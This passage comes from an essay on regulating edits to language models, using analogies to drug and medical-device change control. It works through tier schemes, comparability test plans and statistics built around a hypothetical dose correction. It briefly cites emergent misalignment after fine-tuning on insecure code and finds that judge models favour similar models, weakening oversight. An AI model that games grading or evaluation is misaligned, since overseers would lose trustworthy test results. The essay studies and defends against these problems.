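The component trigger is the hardest to game because it requires no measurement, but its list of components doesn't mention steering vectors or clamped features. A feature edit might therefore trigger no duty unless its effects showed up in the behavioural tests. Weight edits have a similar gap. As with Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold for notices, an edit to the zorvadine dose would probably trigger no duty, whether it corrected the limit or set it to 400 mg by mistake.

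### A tier scheme for model edits

Like the device rule, the scheme below starts from the harm an edit could cause. Its default is based on the EU's Type IB. No public authority approves edits to most models, so under this scheme a reviewer who took no part in the edit approves it. "Customers" are the companies that build products on the model.

| Tier | Which edits | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
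| Prior approval | A failure could cause serious harm, or the edit changes a safeguard | The reviewer approves the full test results before release, and customers get notice |
| Notice and wait | Every edit that fits no other tier | Customers get 14 days to test the edited snapshot before it replaces the old one |
| Release and notify | The edit restores documented behaviour, and a failure could do no serious harm | Customers get notice on the day of release |
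| Record only | Outputs stay the same apart from rounding | An engineer compares the outputs and files the record |

Moving a constant steering vector into a stored bias belongs in the lowest tier, because it doesn't change the model's answers. The 14-day period is a judgement call, based on the fact that customers need time to rerun their own tests, but probably less than the 30 days a drug regulator gets to examine a notification. If a customer finds a serious problem within the 14 days, the edit moves up to the prior approval tier.

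The reviewer should confirm the tier of every edit above "record only", because the engineer who made the edit has an interest in a low tier. An unexpected test result raises an edit's tier, but a good result doesn't lower it, because that would reward providers for choosing tests that find nothing. A provider can earn a lower tier for a class of edits, as Q12 allows for well-understood processes, but it should get the reviewer's agreement before making the next edit.

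### Four edits classified

Under the scheme, three of the following edits fall into ordinary tiers and the fourth goes through an emergency route. The last column gives the most likely result under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal.

| Edit | Tier | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the zorvadine dose | Prior approval | None |
| Clamping a feature to reduce flattery | Notice and wait | Drift, if the tests detect it |
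| Unlearning hazardous knowledge | Prior approval | Capability |
| Urgent safety patch | Emergency release, then prior approval | Capability, if refusals change enough |

The dose correction needs prior approval because a mistake in it could cause an overdose, and the edit may also change the doses the model gives for related medicines. A reviewer could reasonably prefer to release it at once, since the US drug rule lets a company strengthen a dosage instruction on a label as soon as the FDA receives notice. However, adding a sentence to a label doesn't change the label's other instructions.

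Another reviewer might argue that the edit only restores the model to its specification. Whether it does depends on the specification's wording. If the specification requires the assistant to give the limit currently in force, the old answer was a fault and the edit repairs it. If it specifies "60 mg", the edit changes the specification. In a similar pair of FDA device examples, laboratory software mixes up old and new records. The maker can fix the code and document the change if the code departed from a correct specification, but has to continue to the questions about risk if a badly worded requirement caused the fault. The wording matters less under the tier scheme, because restoring documented behaviour qualifies for a lower tier only if a failure could do no serious harm.

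Prior approval need not be slow. The US drug rule lets a company request expedited review on public health grounds. In the sample record, nine days passed between the regulator's notice and the approval. The provider could have used those nine days better by adding the new limit to its own system prompt and warning other companies on the first day.

The second edit clamps a feature that is active when the model flatters users. The default tier fits because excessive praise rarely causes serious injury. A reviewer could argue for a stricter tier because the clamp runs in every conversation and feature labels are unreliable, so the edit might also make the model colder towards people in distress. Another could favour a more lenient tier, since the provider can switch the clamp off in seconds.

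The strength of the clamp can help the reviewer decide how much notice or approval to ask for. Clamping a feature to zero changes only the tokens where the feature is active, and the provider can count them. A negative setting changes every token. The reviewer could reasonably accept the default tier for a zero clamp that affects 2% of tokens, but ask for prior approval if the setting is negative or if the assistant offers emotional support.

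Unlearning seems to deserve a light tier because it is meant to make the model safer. The US drug rule partly supports this, since it lets a company add a quality test as soon as the FDA receives the notice. A reviewer could also argue that a failed unlearning edit leaves the public no worse off if every other safeguard stays in place.

But unlearned knowledge can survive or return, and a provider that believes it is gone may relax the classifier that used to block questions about it. Unlearning may also remove related knowledge that people need, such as how to treat a poisoning. Prior approval is the better choice because the edit is an intended change to a safeguard. A provider that needs protection sooner can tighten the classifier while the reviewer examines the edit.

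### Urgent patches

Drug regulators handle emergencies in two ways. Under an expedited US review, the company must still wait for approval. Under the EU's procedure for urgent safety restrictions, a company can notify the authorities of a restriction when new information affects the safe use of a medicine. If none objects within 24 hours, the restriction counts as accepted. The company must then apply within 15 days for the corresponding variation to the medicine's marketing authorisation.

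Suppose users discover a phrase that makes the medicines assistant leave out its overdose warnings. An engineer can stop this within an hour by adding a steering vector, but full tests would take five days. Immediate release is the better choice if

e × h × d > p × s × t

- h is the number of harmful answers a day without the patch, and e is the share of them that the patch prevents.
- d is the number of days that full testing would take.
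- p is the chance that the patch has a serious side effect that testing would have caught.
- s is the number of harmful answers a day that this side effect would cause.
- t is the number of days before the provider notices the side effect and withdraws the patch.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the fault causes 40 harmful answers a day and the patch would prevent 90% of them. Waiting five days to release it would then allow 0.9 × 40 × 5 = 180 preventable harmful answers. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the patch makes the assistant refuse 2,000 genuine questions about overdoses a day. If the provider would take two days to notice, immediate release would cause an expected 0.1 × 2,000 × 2 = 400 wrongful refusals. Counting each refusal as equal to one harmful answer, the provider should wait. If it would notice in six hours, the expected number of refusals falls to 50, and it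 should release the patch immediately. The two options are equal if it would take just under 22 hours to notice.

A short test can change the decision. Spending two hours testing the edit on genuine overdose questions would allow about three more harmful answers. If that test reduced the chance of the side effect from 10% to 2%, the expected number of harmful answers from releasing the edit would fall from 400 to 80, even with slow monitoring. An emergency may justify skipping most tests, but hardly ever the test for the most dangerous side effect anyone can think of. The formula treats all harmful answers as equally bad, and p is a guess, so a close result shouldn't decide the matter.

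A strict reviewer would refuse any untested edit and restrict the service instead, for instance by blocking messages that contain the phrase or by sending all overdose questions to a fixed page with an emergency number. Restricting the service is closer to what the EU procedure is for, and its effects are much easier to predict. It fails when users can easily reword the phrase, or when the fixed page gives too little help to somebody who has just taken too many tablets. In those cases, a more permissive reviewer has good reason to accept the patch.

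The provider also decides which edits to call urgent, and without conditions it would soon use the emergency route for ordinary ones. It should tell the reviewer before releasing the patch, and withdraw it if the reviewer objects within 24 hours. It should also set the patch to expire after 15 days unless the reviewer has approved the full test results by then. This is stricter than the EU rule, which only requires an application within 15 days, but steering vectors are easy to switch off. If the provider wrote the patch into the weights, it would have to keep the old file ready to restore, and that file still contains the fault.

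## Testing whether the edited model still matches the original

To show that an edited model still matches the original, a provider has to rule out any difference large enough to matter. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will usually find none. Makers of biological drugs face the same problem when they change a manufacturing process. They use comparability testing to check whether the new product is close enough to the old one for earlier safety evidence to still apply. For an edited model, 860 prompts can be enough to rule out a one-point loss of accuracy, but ruling out a rare harm can take 30,000.

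### How drug makers show comparability

A biological drug is a large molecule, usually a protein, made by living cells. A small change in the manufacturing process can alter how the protein folds or which sugars attach to it. The ICH guideline Q5E, published in the EU as the European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), explains how a maker can show that such a change did no harm. The products before and after the change must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the maker must know enough about the drug to predict that the remaining differences won't affect safety or efficacy. A change that significantly improves the drug can also make the two products non-comparable, though a regulator may still accept it.

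The maker sets its criteria first, then compares the structure, biological activity and impurities of the two products in the laboratory. If the laboratory results settle the question, no animal or clinical study is required. The maker should consider such studies if the products look alike but the laboratory methods are too weak to detect the differences that matter, though more laboratory work may also be enough in that case. It should also consider them if it has found a difference and can't rule out harm. More laboratory data will then probably not help, because the open question is how the difference affects patients.

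Q5E also warns against relying on the tests that a maker runs on every batch before release, because they are meant to confirm routine quality, not to describe the product fully. It recommends measuring an important property with methods based on different principles. It also recommends storing the product under stress, because heat and time can reveal differences that don't show in a fresh sample.

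### Eprex: a harm that the usual tests missed

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Patients with chronic kidney disease take it for anaemia. In 1998, in most countries outside the United States, the manufacturer replaced the human albumin that stabilised the drug with a detergent, polysorbate 80. It did this to remove a theoretical risk of infection.

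Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own erythropoietin, and their bodies almost stopped producing red cells. Doctors had linked three cases to this type of drug in the decade before 1998. By June 2004 the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had attributed 206 cases among kidney patients to Eprex, according to *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005). Some of these researchers worked for the company.

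Investigators examined the manufacturing process and the contents of the syringes and found no irregularity that could explain the cases. An experimental chromatography test, which separates a liquid into its components, then showed unexpected peaks from compounds in the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers. The new detergent had apparently drawn these compounds into the drug. In mice, they strengthened the immune reaction to another protein. The company had used rubber stoppers since 1994, so the harm probably came from the new detergent's effect on the stoppers.

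Between 2001 and 2003, patients who injected the new formulation under the skin from syringes with uncoated stoppers had 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years. With coated stoppers the rate was 0.26, but that rate is based on a single case, so the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from 3 to about 700. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for Eprex without albumin and 6 with it, and reported that incidence fell by 83% after doctors and pharmacists changed how they stored, handled and administered the drug. Coated stoppers were introduced during the same years, so it is hard to say how much each change reduced the incidence.

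A clinical trial would have been a poor way to find this problem because, at 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, it would need about 6,500 patient-years to have a 95% chance of including even one case. Nobody had a reason to run the right laboratory test, which could have detected the compounds in a few syringes.

An edited model can also work poorly with parts of the service that nobody changed. A steering vector might work well on the bare model but cause false alarms in an output filter designed for the old style of answer. The provider should therefore test the complete service as well as the model.

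### Myozyme: a difference of unknown importance

Myozyme is an enzyme that treats Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder. In 2006, the FDA approved Myozyme made in 160-litre batches. Genzyme, the maker, could not meet demand at that scale and applied to use 2,000-litre batches. The larger process gave the enzyme slightly different carbohydrates, which affect how muscle takes it up. Genzyme (2008) announced in April that the FDA had classified the enzyme from the two scales as "two different products". Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* reports that the agency required separate clinical data for the larger scale, although the European regulator had already approved it.

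The clinical data did not settle the matter either. In a trial of 90 patients with the late-onset form, those on the 2,000-litre product improved their six-minute walking distance by 28 metres more than those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 54 metres. In *Statistical Comments*, a review of the trial for the FDA, Kammerman (2008) reported a p-value of 0.035 under a standard analysis but 0.06 under one that reflected how the trial had assigned patients to groups. Kammerman also objected to methods that Genzyme had adopted after seeing the data. And because the trial compared the product only with placebo, it could not show that the product worked as well as the earlier version.

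Genzyme started a trial in infants to compare the 160-litre product directly with one made in 4,000-litre batches. It planned to enrol 24 patients but had enrolled four, only one of them on the larger-scale product, when the FDA declared the two products comparable in August 2014. The company then stopped the trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) concludes that four patients were too few to draw any conclusion about comparability. BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* contrasts the FDA's 2014 finding with its 2008 decision. The 2014 finding doesn't prove the 2008 decision wrong, because it concerned a different scale and came after six more years of experience.

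European and American regulators shared the Q5E guideline and still disagreed, because the guideline leaves it to their judgement whether a difference matters. A provider that edits a model is also free to decide which differences matter, and has a commercial reason to judge them unimportant. It should therefore write down, before testing, which differences will trigger further work.

### A test plan for an edit

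Unlike a new drug process, an edit is supposed to change something. The provider has to show that the edit made the intended change and that everything else stayed close enough to the original. The plan below tests both for the zorvadine correction.

| Group | Prompts | Pass mark, set before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Direct questions about the maximum dose | 40 mg in 300 of 300 answers |
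| Rephrasings | Brand name, misspellings, patients' own words, other languages | The old limit in none of 300 answers |
| Implications | Numbers of tablets, missed doses, whether 60 mg is safe | No unsafe answer in 300 |
| Unrelated abilities | General benchmarks, doses of related medicines | Accuracy loss below 1 point; no correct dose becomes wrong |
| Refusals | Harmless medical questions, requests for lethal doses | Each refusal rate within 1 point of the original |
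| Dangerous capabilities | The tests behind the original safety assessment | No gain above the margin set for each test |

The edit in the sample record would fail this plan because the edited model gave 39 wrong answers about numbers of tablets. The reviewer could still approve the release for the reasons given in that record, but the record should then show that the reviewer accepted a known failure.

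After a rank-one edit that corrects a single dose, a short version of the dangerous-capability tests is enough at first. If any result changes, the provider should run the full set. After fine-tuning, the provider should always include open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, because emergent misalignment appears in the answers. The provider should also run the test plan on every compressed copy and in long conversations, which are the closest equivalent to the months of warm storage used to test a drug's stability.

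These automated tests correspond to the drug maker's laboratory work. Suppose they find no wrong doses but show that answers about overdoses have become 15% shorter. Another 10,000 automated prompts would only measure the shortening more precisely. To learn whether the shorter answers matter, the provider could ask pharmacists to work through realistic cases with both versions, without telling them which is which. Such a study is slow and expensive, so it makes sense only when the automated tests have found an unexplained difference or can't measure what matters.

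If another language model grades the answers, it should not be closely related to the edited model, which makes the original model about the worst available judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade free-text answers without a key and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

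### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

Suppose the original model answers 190 of 200 prompts correctly, and the edited model answers 184 of another 200. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.22, so the provider can truthfully report no significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a loss of seven percentage points. A provider that wanted to report no significant difference could make that result more likely by testing fewer prompts.

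*Incidence of erythropoietin antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia* later followed patients who used Eprex syringes with coated stoppers and found 35.8 cases per 100,000 patient-years, compared with 14.0 for competing drugs. The rates were "not significantly different", but the confidence interval for their ratio ran from 0.43 to 15.31, so the data were consistent with anything from less than half the competitors' risk to 15 times as much. The intervals around the two rates correspond to only three cases among the Eprex patients and two among the others.

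For a non-inferiority test, the provider chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it will accept. The test reverses the burden of proof by assuming, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out, that the new model is worse by more than this margin unless the data show otherwise. If the provider tests too few prompts, the data can't refute that assumption and the edit fails. Refusals need an equivalence test, which applies the same check once in each direction, because a shift either way is a problem.

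It helps to give both models the same prompts. Some answers will be negative flips, which were right and became wrong, and others will be positive flips, which went the other way. With b negative and c positive flips among n prompts, the largest loss that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is approximately

L = (b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c)/n

The edit passes if L is below the margin. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) instead uses the same counts in McNemar's test to detect that a changed model has deteriorated. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 indicates a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The two methods can disagree, as these invented results show.

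| Prompts | Negative flips | Positive flips | McNemar statistic | Significant difference | L, in points | Loss below 1 point shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | No | 0.7 | Yes |
| 860 | 15 | 9 | 1.5 | No | 1.6 | No |
| 100,000 | 600 | 480 | 13.3 | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |

The last row shows the opposite problem from a small test, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin, and *NOLLI* calls the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

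A margin is meaningful only if the provider sets it before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on model activations, tested a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell inside it, but the paper rightly treats this result as exploratory. Alternatively, the provider can publish L so that readers can apply their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by reporting the tightest margin its data support.

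The accuracy loss allowed in the edited model should depend on how much harm that loss would do. For an assistant that answers a million questions a day, a drop of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong answers daily, which may be tolerable for trivia but not for questions about drug doses.

### How many prompts a test needs

For a non-inferiority test with a one-sided error rate of 5% and a 90% chance of passing an edit that truly changes nothing on average, the number of prompts is

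n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V/δ² ≈ 8.56 × V/δ²

where δ is the margin and V measures how much the comparison varies from prompt to prompt. If each model gets its own prompts and both are 95% accurate, V is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. A margin of one point then requires 8.56 × 0.095/0.01² ≈ 8,100 prompts per model.

If both models get the same prompts, V is the share of prompts that only one of them answers correctly. A direct edit leaves most answers unchanged, so this share can be very small. If it is 1%, the test needs about 860 prompts.

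| Goal | Assumption | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss below 1 point | Separate prompts, both models 95% accurate | 8,100 per model |
| Loss below 1 point | Same prompts, 4% flip | 3,400 |
| Loss below 1 point | Same prompts, 1% flip | 860 |
| Loss below 0.5 points | Same prompts, 1% flip | 3,400 |
| Harm rate below 1 in 10,000 | No harmful answer seen | 30,000 |
| Harm rate below 1 in 10,000 | One harmful answer seen | 47,400 |

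The figure of 860 prompts is fragile because it assumes that the provider already knows the flip rate, and it leads to a verdict based on about nine flips. A small pilot can estimate the rate, but a careful provider would still double the number of prompts, since running them is cheap. Grading them by hand costs more, but *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that a prompt needs no human label if both versions give the same final answer, because it can't be a flip.

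Detecting rare harms takes far more prompts. If an edited model gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, so a provider needs about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the number rises to about 37,500. At just below that rate, a service with a million requests a day could produce almost 100 harmful answers daily.

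The same rule applies to the smaller tests. The 300 clean answers in the test plan put the failure rate below 1%. In the sample record, 700 questions about 14 related medicines produced no changed dose. That would limit the rate to 0.4% if the questions were independent, but the 50 questions about each medicine are not, because an edit that shifts its dose will probably change most of those answers. If the 14 medicines were a random sample of a larger group, the result would show only that the edit had disturbed fewer than about 19% of that group.

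### Capability profiles and agreement scores

A single measure of the distance between two models would be convenient, and Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two kinds. One starts from a capability profile, a list of levels that a model reaches in broad cognitive domains. They use four domains. With Cₒ for the original model's levels and Cₐ for the altered model's, the distance can be

L1 = Σᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|  or  L∞ = maxᵢ |Cₒ,ᵢ − Cₐ,ᵢ|

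If the original model has levels (5.0, 4.0, 6.0, 5.0) across four domains and the edited model has (4.6, 4.0, 6.2, 5.1), the absolute differences are 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The L1 distance is their sum, 0.7, and the L∞ distance is the largest of them, 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every domain, and because the distances of successive changes add up to the total distance as long as no change reverses an earlier one. L∞ is better for detecting damage concentrated in one domain.

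The other kind compares individual answers. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to correct for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ) p₂(oᵢ)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(|O(x)| − 1)

- p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer option oᵢ.
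- p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option.
- |O(x)| is the number of options in question x.

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. If a provider has only the models' chosen answers, it can assign each chosen answer a probability of 1. Suppose both models score 95% on four-option questions and choose the same option 99% of the time. Then the agreement expected from independent models, c_exp, is 0.95² + 0.05²/3 ≈ 0.903, and κ is (0.99 − 0.903)/(1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.90.

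When CAPA is computed from full probabilities, it can make an unedited model appear unrelated to an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model always gives 90% to the correct option and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Compared with its copy, c_obs is 0.9² + 3 × (0.1/3)² ≈ 0.813, and c_exp is also 0.813, so κ is 0. This does little harm when Goel and colleagues compare many different models, but a provider checking an edit has to compute the original's score against itself first and use that as the baseline.

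Most direct edits are narrow, so change control should compare the edited model's individual answers with the original's. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is better for narrow changes and that capability profiles suit broad ones. They favour profiles for deciding whether an altered model is legally new, which is reasonable because the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and comparing answers across every possible task would take an impractical number of benchmarks.

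Suppose the 10,000 medical questions in the earlier example, five of them about zorvadine, each have four options, and the model gets 95% right overall but those five wrong. A correct edit changes the five answers to 40 mg, and a botched one changes them to 400 mg. Neither edit would visibly change a profile of four broad domains. CAPA, computed from the chosen answers, is 0.995 in both cases. On the zorvadine questions alone, it is 0 for the correct edit and −0.5 for the botched one, so a narrow set of questions does detect the change. But the provider can't tell from these scores which edit could kill somebody, so someone has to compare the answers with the correct dose.

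### Answers that were right and become wrong

Counting negative flips, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong, comes closer to measuring what users notice. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examine updates to open models of seven to nine billion weights. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey. On one programming benchmark, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved.

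Those updates replaced whole models, and a single rank-one edit should cause far fewer flips. But a direct edit usually leaves average performance almost unchanged, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old one.

The record has to define the negative flip rate, because researchers use two definitions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the flips by all the prompts, while Sheng and Lu divide by the prompts the old model answered correctly. If the old model gets 400 of 1,000 prompts right and the new one gets 100 of those 400 wrong, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 25% by the second.

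A non-inferiority test allows some answers to go from right to wrong as long as enough others go from wrong to right, which is acceptable for trivia. For maximum doses, emergency advice and similar questions, the provider should keep a separate list on which no answer may go from right to wrong. It should also run the original model twice, since random sampling can change an answer without any edit. The list would not catch the botched zorvadine edit, which changed the answer from 60 mg to 400 mg, because the old answer was already wrong. Only the test of the edit's target would find that error.

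Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could predict flips. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text more often helped. No signal was best for every update. As a proof of concept, they sent high-risk questions back to the old model. A provider could do the same while it investigates an edit, except for questions about the fact that the edit corrected.

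### Comparing the insides of the two models

For a weight edit, the provider can first subtract one weight file from the other. After the zorvadine edit, only one matrix should differ, and any other difference means that something else has changed. A feature edit leaves the files identical, so the provider has to compare activations on the same text. One measure that Sheng and Lu tested is representation drift:

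drift = 1 − cos(h_old, h_new)

where h_old and h_new are the two models' activation vectors in the last layer. In the two-number example of a rank-one edit, the target's output moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a drift of 0.29. The output for the unrelated input moved from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4), a drift of only 0.03. Drift depends on direction alone, so a vector that doubled in length would show none.

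Feature dictionaries can give a more specific answer, as they did when Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature. But an autoencoder can show only features already in its dictionary. A crosscoder avoids part of this problem by learning one dictionary from both models' activations. Each feature gets a separate direction in each model, and if one direction is close to zero, the feature probably exists only in the other model.

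Internal comparisons are a poor basis for a pass mark because a provider may find a clear difference without knowing its effect, as with Myozyme's carbohydrates. They are most useful for choosing what to test next, much as the extra peaks led investigators to the Eprex stoppers. A provider could run 100,000 ordinary prompts through both versions, rank the prompts by how much the two versions differ internally, and have people read both answers to the top 500. For the zorvadine edit, this might reveal a changed answer about a medicine outside the 14 that the engineer had thought to check.

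## Approving edits in advance and limiting their accumulation

A provider that expects to make the same kind of edit repeatedly can ask a reviewer to approve the procedure once, then release each edit that passes the agreed tests. The FDA already offers this arrangement to makers of AI-based medical devices. Advance approval suits edits whose likely side effects the tests can cover, such as factual corrections. But it also makes frequent small changes easier, and a series of them can do serious damage even if each new version passes a test against the previous one. Comparing each new version with every version approved so far prevents most of this damage but slows improvement.

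### The three parts of an FDA plan

In December 2022, Congress wrote into US law the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets a medical device maker carry out listed changes without a new submission to the FDA. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The December 2024 edition also explains the three parts of a plan in detail. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission.

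The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

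- Data management covers how the maker collects and labels new data, and how it keeps the test cases away from the people who develop the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a new round of training.
- Performance evaluation sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
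- Update procedures cover how the maker installs the new version, informs users and monitors the device afterwards.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the maker should record the failure and drop the change. FDA allows a repeat test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable when the test equipment was broken, but it also gives the maker an incentive to find an excuse. An AI model provider should let the reviewer confirm the cause before anyone repeats the test.

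The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and explains how the tests control those risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

A table links the planned changes to the protocol. Each change has a row, each of the protocol's four components has a column, and each cell names the method that applies. In FDA's sample table, three changes share one update procedure, but each has its own retraining method and performance test. If a cell in the testing column were empty, a reviewer would see that the maker had planned a change without planning how to test it.

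A maker that departs from its plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. Changing the plan itself usually takes a new submission.

### A patient monitor as an example

FDA illustrates the procedure with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the maker's plan, the retrained software must significantly reduce false alarms and keep its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) within a fixed margin of the original device's.

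In the first scenario, the retrained software meets both conditions. The maker updates the label, tells users, files its records and releases the new version without asking FDA. In the second, the false alarm rate and the sensitivity stay the same, but the maker notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

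Direct edits can lead to a situation much like the second scenario. Suppose a provider edits an assistant to correct a dose and finds that it has also become better at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines. The improvement may be welcome, but it was unintended and nobody has agreed on how to test it, so customers shouldn't start relying on it.

FDA has also authorised such plans for real devices. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports on one such device, GE HealthCare's MIM Contour, which is used in planning cancer treatment. FDA recommends that each authorised device's public summary describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, excluding trade secrets.

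### Changes that a plan cannot cover

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. It should generally also keep the device within its indications, meaning the patients and conditions the device is for, because FDA finds most changes to indications hard to assess in advance. Exceptions include specifying that the device also works with a certain additional component.

The other examples show how narrowly FDA interprets a plan. Software that analyses skin lesions may be extended to new smartphones if their cameras meet the minimum specification in the plan. The manufacturer needs a new submission to use the software with a heat-sensing camera, or to offer it directly to patients instead of their doctors. Software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes can't also be used to detect collapsed lungs under its existing plan, even though it performs equally well on both tasks.

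If the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are right, that difference alone puts the change outside the approved plan. For a language model, the equivalent would be replacing the people or the model grading its answers. If the plan allowed such a replacement, a provider could get a failing edit to pass by choosing a more lenient grader.

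FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates and suggests that makers clearly limit what the software may change by itself. None of the six examples is a chatbot. In August 2026, FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

### Comparability protocols and Article 43(4)

Drug makers have a similar tool. FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) defines a comparability protocol as an advance plan for assessing how a manufacturing change affects a drug's quality. ICH's Q12 guideline calls the same thing a post-approval change management protocol. The company submits the protocol with the original application or later as a major change, so FDA has to approve it before the company can use it.

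An approved protocol often moves the planned change to a lower notification tier if the test data meet its requirements. A change that would have needed approval before sale might then need only 30 days' notice. But the company still reports every change to the agency, whereas a device maker with a PCCP only has to document the change in its own files. The drug version is the better model for direct edits because giving short notice takes a provider little effort, and customers may find side effects that the provider's tests missed.

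Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Such a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it and its effect on performance at the time of the first conformity assessment. The provider must also describe the change in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

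A system hardly "continues to learn" when an engineer overwrites one of its matrices, so a provider of edited models would rely mainly on the exemption for planned changes in the general definition of a substantial modification. Planned changes also get less outside scrutiny than in the United States, because for most uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself and nobody else has to approve its list.

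Other countries may adopt plans like the American ones. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum that gives principles for agencies that want to write their own rules.

### Whether a provider can plan a direct edit

Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably bound a modification's effects beforehand. If they are right, a provider can't fully describe a planned edit. It can state in advance that the assistant will give 40 mg as the maximum dose of zorvadine, but not how the edit will affect the doses it gives for 14 related medicines.

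A plan can avoid this difficulty by specifying the method and the acceptance limits instead of predicting the result. The maker of the patient monitor doesn't know how the retrained software will respond to each patient, but it commits to a method for retraining and testing the software and to discarding any version that fails. The same commitment is possible for an edit that takes a minute to make and can be discarded without loss.

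This reply is convincing only for behaviour the tests cover. A plan for fine-tuning a model on code could include excellent programming tests and still let through the model that recommended violence after being trained on insecure code. FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of planned changes. By the same logic, if a provider can test only a few kinds of behaviour, its plan should allow only edits that have rarely affected other behaviour.

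Factual corrections are a reasonable first candidate for advance approval, since single edits did little damage to unrelated answers in Yang and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning to change a model's tone is a poor candidate because it alters the model's behaviour broadly. A plan for clamping features would need to name the features and the permitted strengths, and should apply to only one version of the model, since Duan found that the best predictor of side effects differed between models.

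### A draft plan for factual corrections

The following plan for the hypothetical medicines assistant covers correcting a manufacturer's contact details and lowering a maximum dose after a notice from the medicines regulator. It excludes raising a dose limit, adding a new use for a medicine, changing what the assistant refuses to answer, and all feature edits. It excludes raising a limit because a mistake could cause an overdose, whereas an incomplete reduction mostly leaves the old error in place.

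| Protocol | Contact details | Lower maximum dose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The manufacturer's current official entry | The regulator's notice; two people check the number and the unit |
| Method | Rank-one edit of one fixed layer, for the company's name | Rank-one edit of the same layer, for the generic name and every brand name |
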